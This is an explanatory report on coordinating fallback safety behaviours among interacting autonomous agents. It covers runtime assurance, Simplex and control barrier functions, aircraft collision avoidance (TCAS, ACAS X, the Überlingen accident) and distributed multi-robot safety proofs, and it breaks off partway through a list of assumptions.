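# Coordinating fallback interventions across many interacting autonomous agents

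## What is a fallback, and when does its safety depend on other agents?

A fallback is the simpler, safer behaviour that an autonomous system switches to when its normal behaviour becomes risky. For example, a warehouse robot stops, a drone lands, a driverless car pulls over, and a trading program withdraws its orders. For a single machine, engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that the fallback will always take over in time. The problem gets harder when many agents (robots, vehicles, aircraft or software systems that choose their own actions) share a road, an airspace, a market or a task. A car that brakes hard to avoid the car ahead endangers the one behind. Coordinating fallbacks means making sure that the agents' protective actions are compatible.

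### Runtime assurance for a single agent

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

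Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports that testing of the system ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, and that more than 600 F-16s carried the software by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Upgrades were still under way in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

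Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, which means checking an agent's actions while it operates and replacing unsafe ones with a fallback. The standard design has four parts. A main controller normally operates the machine. In the F-16 this is the pilot, but in other systems it may be a neural network or a planning program too large for anyone to verify. A monitor tracks the state of the machine and what the main controller is about to do. The fallback is simple enough to verify thoroughly (for the F-16, a roll to wings level and a pull at five times the force of gravity). A switch connects either the main controller or the fallback to the controls.

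This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains its principle, "using simplicity to control complexity", with a sorting program. The program has two sorting routines, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. It runs the fast routine first, but allows it only to rearrange the list, never to alter an item. It then checks whether the output is in order, which is quick. If the output is out of order or the fast routine exceeds its time limit, the program uses the slow routine instead. The program therefore sorts correctly whatever the fast routine does.

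In physical control, unlike in sorting, often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking only whether the machine will still be in a state that the simple controller can handle after it carries out the command. If so, the command is allowed. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

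Engineers then have fairly little to verify. Sha lists three properties: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly under the faults that the designers have assumed. The proof in *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), depends on the range of commands the main controller could issue but not on how it picks among them. Such a controller can still be worth using. In their example, an off-the-shelf drone autopilot flew most of its route well, but at high speed it overshot some turns and hit obstacles. A fallback that takes over only for those moments sacrifices little of the autopilot's performance.

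The guarantee covers safety, not task completion. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) fed a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. With a Simplex-style safety monitor, the mission completion rate was 0.44, the same as with no monitor, because the faulty commands were safe to follow. A monitor that also checked whether the mission was still achievable raised the rate to 0.73.

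### Why the monitor must act early

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to show that "no rule broken so far" is a poor test for a monitor. Three nested sets of states make the idea exact:

- The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The speeding car is in it.
- The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The speeding car has left it, since no brakes will stop it in two feet.
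- The *trigger set* contains the states in which the monitor stays quiet. When the system leaves this set, the fallback takes over.

The names follow Al-Eryani (2026), *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a study of learned controllers in mobile phone networks. Hobbs and colleagues instead use "safe set" for roughly what is called the recoverable set here. The trigger set has to lie inside the recoverable set, and the recoverable set inside the safe set. Al-Eryani calls confusing the safe set with the recoverable set "a common error in applied runtime assurance". A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set triggers the fallback too late to keep the system safe.

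The monitor must switch to the fallback while the robot still has room to stop. If a robot is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 100/10 = 10 m. Any distance above zero is safe, but only distances of 10 m or more are recoverable. Because the monitor checks the robot only at intervals, Desai and colleagues show that it should look two checking intervals ahead. A danger that appears just after one check goes unnoticed until the next, and the fallback, which also runs on a clock, may take up to another interval to issue its first command. The calculation has to allow for the worst the main controller could do during that whole time.

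Suppose the worst case is full acceleration, also at 5 m/s². With ten checks a second, two intervals last 0.2 seconds. In that time the robot could travel 2.1 m and reach 11 m/s, and it would then need another 12.1 m to stop. So the fallback has to take over at 14.2 m. With only two checks a second, it has to take over at 35 m, which leaves the robot much less usable floor.

But users dislike unnecessary interventions, which is a reason for a fallback to act later. The Auto GCAS designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers adopted the criterion that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the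 last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

To check whether a state is recoverable, a monitor can either use a recoverable set that engineers computed beforehand or simulate the fallback from the current state and see where it ends up. Auto GCAS simulates, comparing its predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. Using a precomputed set takes little computation at run time but tends to be overcautious, and computing the set may be infeasible for complicated machines. Simulation uses current information but takes processing time. Designers are still working on this trade-off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does part of the computation beforehand and constructs the region at run time. This added an average of 0.03 milliseconds to a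 50-millisecond control cycle, but the slowest case, which matters most for a safety monitor, took 4.13 milliseconds.

A fallback needs a separate rule for returning control, because if it does so as soon as the system is back inside the trigger set, control can switch back and forth many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) imposes a minimum time under the fallback, since switching quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable alone. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues extend Simplex to groups of agents in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). They use distance from danger instead, setting the margin for returning control at a multiple of the margin for taking it away.

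### The control barrier condition

A switch is abrupt. Many newer systems correct the main controller gradually, and they do it with a control barrier function: a number $h(x)$ that measures the safety margin in state $x$. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The system may take an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and once the margin reaches zero it may not shrink at all.

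Suppose the robot's margin is its distance to the wall minus its stopping distance, and the margin may shrink per second by at most its current value. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, the margin is 10 m and, without braking, shrinks at 10 m/s, which the condition just allows. At the same speed but 15 m away, the margin is 5 m, and the robot must already brake at half strength. At 10 m, the margin is zero and the robot must brake fully. A Simplex switch would have let the robot continue without braking and then braked fully.

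*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which says that a system stays inside the set if the margin never decreases at the set's edge. The modern condition applies throughout the set, so a controller can respond before the system reaches the edge. The paper states that any controller satisfying this condition keeps the system inside the set. It also states that, under mild technical assumptions, if some controller can keep the system inside, then a suitable $\alpha$ exists and the condition can be met. In practice, a small optimisation at every step selects, from the actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the main controller's proposed action.

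All of this assumes that at least one such action exists. The robot facing a wall always has one, because full braking holds the margin constant at any speed. Hobbs and colleagues still advise keeping a separate fallback in case the optimisation finds no solution.

### What a second agent changes

The forecast on which a fallback depends is easy to make when the obstacles don't move, as with walls or the ground under an F-16. In the drone study by Desai and colleagues, all obstacles were static and known in advance.

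Replace the wall with a second, identical robot coming the other way. Each travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 10 m to stop. If both brake at once, a gap of 20 m is enough. If one of them brakes a second late, it covers another 10 m before it begins to slow down, so the gap has to be 30 m. If one never brakes, no gap is enough. The other can stop as early as it likes, and the oncoming robot will still run into it. (Reversing would help. A robot that brakes and then backs away until it matches the other's speed needs a gap of 40 m, plus clear space behind it, which may contain a third robot.)

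A gap of 25 m is recoverable if the second robot brakes now, but not if it brakes a second later, so the first robot's position, speed and brakes are not enough to determine whether the gap is recoverable. With a single agent, recoverability depends only on the machine and its fallback, but with two it depends on both fallbacks and their timing. A proof about either robot alone therefore does not establish it.

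Published safety rules contain the same dependence. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) requires a gap, beyond a fixed clearance, of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the sum of the two robots' braking limits. For the pair above, that is 20²/(2 × (5 + 5)) = 20 m. Adding the two limits assumes that the other robot's brakes are available too.

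*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines the safe distance between oncoming cars as the one that prevents a crash if both brake after a response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of that model, explains that the calculation assumes the worst case, in which both cars accelerate as hard as they can for the full response time and only then brake. If the two robots have a response time of one second and can accelerate at 2 m/s², each covers 11 m while speeding up and 14.4 m while stopping, so the safe gap grows from 20 m to about 51 m. Even this larger gap is safe only if the other robot eventually brakes.

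An agent cannot remove that reliance by being more cautious. If it assumes the worst of its neighbours in every respect, no gap is large enough and it can never share a road with them. It therefore has to make some assumptions about how they will behave. A coordination rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes the agents' fallbacks compatible, and it defines which assumptions each agent may make.

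The barrier condition runs into the same difficulty. For two agents, the margin between them changes with both of their actions, so one inequality constrains two choices. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a central controller can simply pick a suitable pair of actions, whereas two separate controllers cannot independently satisfy the inequality unless they run an agreement protocol. (Their own way round this is to split the burden between the agents beforehand.)

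Fallbacks can clash even inside one aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft with separate protections against hitting the ground, hitting other aircraft and crossing a geofence (a virtual boundary around permitted airspace), all of which may trigger at once. One design deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. Another merges the protections, so the system considers only ways of avoiding a mid-air collision that also avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues judge that merging gives better manoeuvres but costs much more to develop. Both designs depend on one decision-maker with authority over every fallback, which two aircraft with different owners may not have.

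The designers of Auto GCAS handled one multi-agent case by switching the fallback off. The requirements prohibit the recovery manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, presumably because a hard roll and pull that would save a lone jet could wreck one flying just behind a tanker.

Fallbacks can interfere with each other in five ways:

- Conflicting choices: two robots meet in a corridor and both swerve towards the same wall, so that two sensible evasions produce the collision.
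- Infeasibility: neighbours close in on a drone from several sides until no available action keeps it far enough from all of them.
- Deadlock: two vehicles stop for each other at a narrow gap and neither moves again, although both remain perfectly safe.
- Cascade: one car's emergency stop leaves the next car too close, which triggers that car's emergency stop, and so on down the line.
- Overload: a hundred drones receive the order to land at the same moment and there are ten landing pads.

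This report's grouping is not a standard taxonomy, and a real incident can belong to several kinds at once. The distinction is useful mainly because the remedies differ. Collision-avoidance units on airliners resolve conflicting choices by exchanging messages, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Exchanging messages would not add landing pads if a hundred were needed and only ten existed.

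## How do two aircraft avoid choosing the same escape?

Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same altitude, and each can escape by climbing or descending. If each crew picks at random, half the time they both choose the same direction and stay on a collision course. An earlier warning does not change those odds. If the aircraft are 35 seconds from impact, each crew might wait five seconds and then ease into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, as airline systems assume. If only one aircraft manoeuvres, they pass about 710 feet apart. If one climbs and the other descends, the gap is about 1,420 feet, but if both climb, it stays at zero.

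Giving both aircraft the same program can make them more likely to choose the same escape, because in a symmetrical encounter identical programs with identical data always make the same choice. In real encounters, one aircraft is usually a little higher, and it makes sense for that one to climb. But altitude reports come in steps of 25 or 100 feet, and each aircraft works from its own slightly late estimate of where the other is. When the two are nearly level, each computer may therefore calculate that its own aircraft is higher. Something other than their relative positions then has to determine which one climbs.

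### How TCAS works

Large airliners have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to coordinate their escapes since the early 1990s. The US Congress required it after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. More than 25,000 aircraft carried it by the time *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) described how it works. TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers and is a last resort for when they have failed to keep aircraft apart. It gives the pilots instructions, whereas the F-16's Auto GCAS takes over the controls.

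A TCAS unit sends out a radio query once a second, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The unit calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. Ground radar uses the same frequencies, so each additional TCAS unit leaves transponders less time to answer ground radar. Each unit therefore counts the others nearby and may reduce its transmitting power to try to keep any transponder from spending more than 2% of its time answering TCAS. The total can still exceed 2% in crowded airspace, because a unit with even less power would detect traffic too late to protect its own aircraft.

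TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest. It issues a *traffic advisory* 20 to 48 seconds before that moment, depending on altitude. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft but do not yet manoeuvre. If the threat grows, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The shorter times apply at low altitude, where the assumed climb gains only about 210 feet in 15 seconds.

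TCAS chooses a direction by comparing a standard climb with a standard descent. Assuming that the other aircraft will continue in a straight line, it picks the manoeuvre that leaves more vertical distance when the two aircraft are closest. The logic is also biased against sending an aircraft through the other's altitude, according to the US aviation regulator's guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (FAA, 2024).

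TCAS then looks for the weakest order in that direction that still gives enough separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and has to pass at least 400 feet above another. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough. If the other aircraft were 100 feet higher, the order would be "don't descend", and if it were 100 feet higher still, "climb". Using the weakest order also protects other aircraft nearby, since controllers often stack traffic only 1,000 feet apart. The FAA warns crews that an excessive response can bring them into conflict with another aircraft.

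A message between the aircraft then makes the two choices compatible. Usually one unit declares a threat slightly before the other. It checks that no message has arrived, chooses a direction and transmits its choice over the transponder link. When the other unit declares a threat, it excludes any advisory in the same direction. If both declare a threat at the same moment, both may choose to climb. TCAS breaks the tie using the unique 24-bit address of each aircraft's Mode S transponder, which every aircraft with TCAS carries. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its advisory, and the one with the higher address reverses.

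The address is useful because it exists before the aircraft meet and should be unique, so the crews have nothing to negotiate. It does not indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb. According to the FAA, TCAS does not track a Mode S aircraft that has the same address as its own aircraft, so two aircraft that shared an address by mistake would get no warning of each other.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Equipping the second aircraft therefore cuts the remaining risk almost eightfold.

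### How ACAS X keeps the same rule

TCAS consists of many if-then rules, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one will affect the rest. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), instead uses a table that gives the expected penalty for every possible advisory, given the relative altitude, vertical speeds, time remaining and previous advisory. Engineers compute the table beforehand, working backwards from the moment of closest approach. They assign a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The calculation treats the other aircraft's movements and the pilot's reaction time as random. In flight, ACAS X averages the penalties over the positions where the other aircraft might be and selects the advisory with the lowest average penalty.

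In some states just before a collision, neither climbing nor descending is enough to avoid it. The table then recommends no advisory, because an alert would incur a penalty and bring no benefit. Coordination messages cannot help in these infeasible cases.

Katz and colleagues describe a more ambitious method in which the aircraft share all their sensor data and jointly select the best pair of manoeuvres. In principle this gives better results, but it takes more communication and computation, and it is difficult when the data are very uncertain. ACAS X also has to work with TCAS, which many aircraft will carry for years, so it keeps a leader-follower scheme. The aircraft with the lower address chooses first and sends "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend", and the follower chooses from the advisories that remain.

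ACAS X enforces the message by changing the costs of the follower's advisories. Suppose the follower's table gives a cost of 10 for climbing and 14 for descending. When "Do Not Climb" arrives, the software adds a large penalty, say 1,000, to every climbing advisory, so descending now has the lowest cost. Letting the leader choose first has raised the follower's cost by only 4, but the increase could be much larger if the follower were already climbing fast.

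In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) prove general conditions under which an advisory is safe. Engineers can compare the ACAS X advisory table with these conditions, whereas checking the whole table directly is not feasible because it has, by the paper's count, half a trillion cases or more. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew straight. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a two-player game, because two pilots who both want to avoid a collision may still pick manoeuvres that interfere.

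The proof guarantees that, from any state that meets its conditions, the protected aircraft has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision whatever the other pilot does within set limits, such as a maximum vertical acceleration. The proof needs such limits because no strategy is guaranteed to escape an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. The two braking robots in the previous section needed the same kind of assumption about each other.

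### Turns and third aircraft

TCAS never orders a turn, because its estimate of bearing is too rough. The FAA notes that an aircraft converging at 90 degrees can appear on the display to be converging at 45. Turns are also harder to coordinate. Up and down mean the same in both cockpits, so choosing the opposite direction always works. Left and right depend on which way each aircraft is pointing:

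- When one aircraft overtakes another, both have the same left and right. They should turn in opposite directions.
- When they meet head-on, one aircraft's left is the other's right. They should both turn right or both turn left, because opposite turns would take them to the same side.
- When their paths cross at an angle, the best pair of turns is less clear and depends on their positions and speeds.

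ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, therefore has a second table for coordination. The leader looks up its own turn in the main table, then uses the coordination table to choose which message to send. Engineers compute the coordination table in much the same way as the main one, but with messages in place of manoeuvres.

Vertical escapes are harder to coordinate when a third aircraft is involved. Three aircraft that meet at one altitude cannot all move in different directions, because they can only climb or descend. One has to stay roughly level while the others pass above and below it. TCAS first finds the best advisory against each of the other aircraft as if that aircraft were the only one nearby. If the advisories agree on a direction, TCAS issues the strongest one. If they conflict, it applies a set of hand-written rules.

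ACAS X scores every manoeuvre against each intruder separately, keeps the worst score for each manoeuvre, and picks the manoeuvre whose worst score is best. Suppose one intruder is slightly above and another slightly below, with these invented scores (higher is better):

| Manoeuvre | Against the intruder above | Against the intruder below | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −90 | −5 | −90 |
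| Level off | −40 | −35 | −40 |
| Descend | −5 | −80 | −80 |

ACAS X would choose to level off, although that is not the best response to either intruder alone. This "max-min" method avoids trading safety from one intruder for safety from another. But each score comes from a two-aircraft encounter, so the method does not plan for what the intruders may do to avoid each other. This rarely matters for airliners, because most encounters involve a single intruder. Drones in one operator's swarm, however, may have several close neighbours all the time.

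The versions for unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu, the latter for small drones) and for helicopters (ACAS Xr) order gentler climbs and descents than airliners use, and compensate with turns. In 2024 the FAA listed systems that combine vertical and horizontal manoeuvres as still in development. The standards for ACAS Xr were still in draft in January 2026, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

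The NTSB reports that even ACAS Xa, the airliner version, was not yet in service anywhere, although its standard dates from 2018. European regulators did not recognise that standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install the system until they could certify it for Europe. No rule requires airlines to switch, although in FAA studies ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts.

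### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Both aircraft had TCAS, and the two units had issued compatible orders.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and controlled from Zurich, where one controller was working while a colleague rested. The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended.

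*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructs the Boeing's last half-minute. Two seconds after the advisory, the crew switched off the autopilot and began to descend. Twelve seconds later, TCAS instructed them to increase the descent, and they reached about 2,600 feet per minute. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to "increase climb". The Boeing's copilot called "descend hard" two seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

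The BFU lists two immediate causes of the accident. The controllers did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS order. It also blames the published rules on TCAS, which it found "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The two TCAS units had a rule for coordinating with each other, but the crews had no equally clear rule for which order to follow when TCAS and the controller disagreed. Any group of agents with more than one overseer needs a rule for such conflicts.

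TCAS can reverse a pair of advisories if an encounter goes wrong. If it had done so, the Tupolev's crew would have received an order to descend, which they were already doing, and the Boeing's crew an order to climb. Kuchar and Drumm list four conditions that version 7 of TCAS required for a reversal:

1. The aircraft that starts the reversal has priority, meaning the lower address. The other aircraft reverses only when the priority aircraft's unit directs it to.
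2. TCAS predicts that the current advisory will not give enough separation.
3. TCAS predicts that the reversed advisory will.
4. The aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically. This is meant to prevent reversals just as they cross in altitude.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so only its unit could start a reversal. That unit assumed that the crew were climbing as ordered, which they never did, and it predicted enough separation until the last few seconds. The second condition therefore failed. Kuchar and Drumm found that the aircraft would probably have collided even if the addresses had been swapped. The Boeing's unit would have met the first three conditions, but the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude throughout.

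Researchers funded by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, proposed that TCAS compare an aircraft's recent vertical movement with its advisory and, if they disagree, predict the aircraft's path from its actual vertical speed. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot condition. Together, the two changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. Reversals are still not always safe, because in the wrong encounter they reduce separation, and the crews may have only a few seconds to respond.

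The NTSB describes the reversal logic in the later version 7.1 as improved. But in 2024 the FAA still permitted version 7.0 in US airspace, along with version 6.04A, which predates reversals between two coordinating aircraft, so aircraft with the newer logic still share airspace with aircraft that lack it. FAA guidance is now clear that resolution advisories take precedence over any instruction from air traffic control.

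### Do pilots follow the advisories?

After the accident, investigators searched European records for cases in which a crew flew against an advisory, TCAS did not reverse, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Kuchar and Drumm report ten confirmed events, including Überlingen. Eurocontrol estimated that in Europe such situations arose more than fifty times a year and would cause a collision about once every four years.

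Kuchar and Drumm's own laboratory monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. It recorded 1,725 resolution advisories, about one for every 116 flight hours. For advisories to climb, the researchers compared what the pilots did with the response that TCAS assumes:

| Response to an advisory to climb | Share |
|---|---|
| As assumed: within 5 seconds, reaching 1,500 feet per minute | 13% |
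| In the right direction, but slower or weaker than assumed | 63% |
| In the opposite direction | 24% |

When climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, a crew that takes ten seconds to react instead of five ends up 125 feet lower. That difference matters little with 35 seconds' warning, but with 15 seconds it is more than half of the total height gain.

The 24% is less alarming than it looks, because some of those pilots could probably see the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to climb. Around Boston, controllers often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by eye in good weather, and TCAS has no information about this. A pilot who sees the wrong aircraft, or misjudges the right one, can still create the conditions for another collision like Überlingen. These figures are about twenty years old, cover one region and count only advisories to climb. Some autopilots can now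 fly an advisory, and the FAA notes that they may respond faster than a pilot, though more gently. Still, the 62-fold reduction in risk assumes that both crews respond, so it probably overstated the protection in airspace like Boston's at the time.

### Aircraft outside the rule

A coordination rule protects only those who take part in it. What a TCAS aircraft gets depends on the equipment of the aircraft it meets, as the FAA sets out:

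| Equipment on the other aircraft | What the TCAS crew gets |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | No TCAS protection |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | At most a traffic advisory |
| Transponder that reports altitude, but no TCAS | Traffic and resolution advisories, without coordination |
| TCAS in its normal mode | Traffic advisory and coordinated resolution advisories |

Without coordination, two aircraft can choose the same escape, as happened near Boston in April 2005. One crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The other aircraft had no TCAS, and its pilot also began to descend, presumably after seeing the first aircraft. TCAS then instructed the first crew to descend faster, but the other pilot also descended faster. The aircraft came within 0.3 nautical miles horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. TCAS reversed the instruction only as they were passing.

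Even two aircraft with TCAS can temporarily lose coordination. If one crew gets a warning that its aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground, that aircraft's TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends. During that time, the other aircraft's TCAS can still issue advisories to climb or descend, but it can't coordinate them with the first aircraft.

According to the NTSB, TCAS also issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. When engineers set these limits, aircraft waiting to take off were triggering advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these false alarms, but nobody lowered the limits.

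On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on board. The jet had TCAS, and its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, according to Wagner's presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). Pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. No resolution advisory followed because the jet was already too low, and Wagner concludes that TCAS worked as designed. The helicopter had no TCAS and was not required to carry it, so even a resolution advisory would have been uncoordinated. In its report, the NTSB faulted the design of the helicopter routes, the heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by eye, and the controllers' workload.

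Investigators then simulated the encounter with newer equipment. With ACAS Xa on the jet and the altitude limit lowered to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. With a development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter and no change to the jet, it fell by more than 50%. In its recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked for ACAS X on new and existing airliners, a study of lower altitude limits, and ACAS Xr on helicopters around the busiest airports once its standard is ready.

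Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can show them to the crew. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed on a bill with a 2031 mandate for this equipment (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). It should help pilots notice each other sooner, but on its own it does not issue resolution advisories or coordinate which aircraft climbs.

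## Can each agent guarantee safety from local information alone?

TCAS coordinates two aircraft by sending a message between them. A robot in a flock of thirty may have several close neighbours at once, and it may not have time to trade proposals with all of them until everyone agrees. The Distributed Simplex Architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2022, avoids this exchange. Each robot senses where its neighbours are and how fast they are moving, then chooses its own action. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the whole group stays safe, but the proof depends on several assumptions, one of which fails in crowds.

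Giving every robot its own ordinary Simplex monitor would not be enough to guarantee safety. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows why, using two components of a single rover. When the battery runs low, the rover's planner falls back to returning to the last charging station. This works only if the way back takes no more energy than the way out. Only the rover's fallback navigation guarantees that, so the navigation has to switch when the planner does. In a flock, forced switches like this could spread from robot to robot. Distributed Simplex instead lets each robot switch independently.

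### Dividing a shared constraint

Each pair of neighbouring robots has a control barrier function, the measure of safety margin introduced earlier. Here the margin is the highest closing speed from which the two robots could still stop in time, minus their actual closing speed:

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{4a\,(d - d_{\min})} - \Delta v.$$

Here, $d$ is the distance between the robots, $d_{\min}$ is the distance that counts as a collision, $a$ is the maximum acceleration of each robot, and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. If both robots can brake at 5 m/s² and $d - d_{\min}$ is 1.25 m, they can stop before colliding from a closing speed of up to 5 m/s. If they are closing at 3 m/s, the margin is 2 m/s.

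The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink. At any given moment, it comes down to one inequality that contains both robots' actions, $u_i$ and $u_j$:

$$P_{ij}u_i + Q_{ij}u_j \le b_{ij}.$$

The terms $P_{ij}$ and $Q_{ij}$ translate each robot's acceleration into its effect on the margin, and $b_{ij}$ is the limit set by the current positions and speeds. Neither robot controls the whole left-hand side. Mehmood and colleagues therefore divide the inequality into two equal halves, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues:

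$$P_{ij}u_i \le b_{ij}/2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_{ij}u_j \le b_{ij}/2.$$

If both halves hold, adding them gives back the original inequality. Each robot can calculate and satisfy its own half from what it senses.

A pair of robots can be safe even if one of them doesn't meet its half of the requirement. Suppose two robots together need 2 m/s² of separating acceleration, so each must contribute 1 m/s². They would be just as safe if one contributed all 2 m/s² and the other none, but the equal split doesn't allow this. The researchers accept that the split may restrict the robots more than necessary because it saves several rounds of communication.

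The equal split is a coordination rule, like TCAS's use of aircraft addresses to break ties, so "local information" here means local sensing plus a rule that all agents already share.

A robot with six neighbours has six of these half-constraints, plus its own physical limits. Among the actions that satisfy all of them, its fallback picks the one that increases the margins fastest, giving the most weight to the smallest margins. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The fallback ignores the robot's task. When it ran all the time, the robots moved safely out of each other's sensing range and the flock broke up.

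### When the fallback takes over

In the flocking experiments, each robot's monitor runs ten times a second and predicts every margin over the next tenth of a second. It assumes that the robot will follow the command its main controller proposes, and that each neighbour will follow whatever command would shrink the margin most. If any margin could become negative, the fallback takes over. The 2020 version also assumed the worst possible command from the robot itself, so it could intervene even when the main controller proposed a harmless command.

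This worst-case assumption is workable because it covers only one step. In a tenth of a second, a neighbour accelerating at 5 m/s² changes its speed by 0.5 m/s and ends up just 2.5 cm from where it would otherwise have been.

The test for returning control is stricter. The main controller resumes only if all the margins would stay positive over the next several steps, even with the worst command from every robot, including the monitor's own.

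### Why the whole group stays safe

The proof is by induction, one step at a time. Suppose that every pair of robots is now in a recoverable state, and consider any one pair:

- If at least one of the two robots is under its main controller, its monitor has just checked that the margin will stay positive whatever the other robot does. The pair will still be recoverable at the next step.
- If both robots are using their fallbacks, each satisfies its half of the constraint. Together the halves give the full barrier condition, so the margin cannot fall below zero.

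Every pair is therefore recoverable one step later, and the same argument applies to each step after that. A robot does not need information about whether a neighbour is using its fallback. Thirty robots form 435 pairs, but each robot handles only its own pairs with neighbours in range.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. Every pair starts in a recoverable state.
2. Each robot accurately senses the position and velocity of every robot within a certain range.
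3. All the robots update their monitors and controllers at the same moments.
4. Every robot follows the scheme, and all are of the same type.
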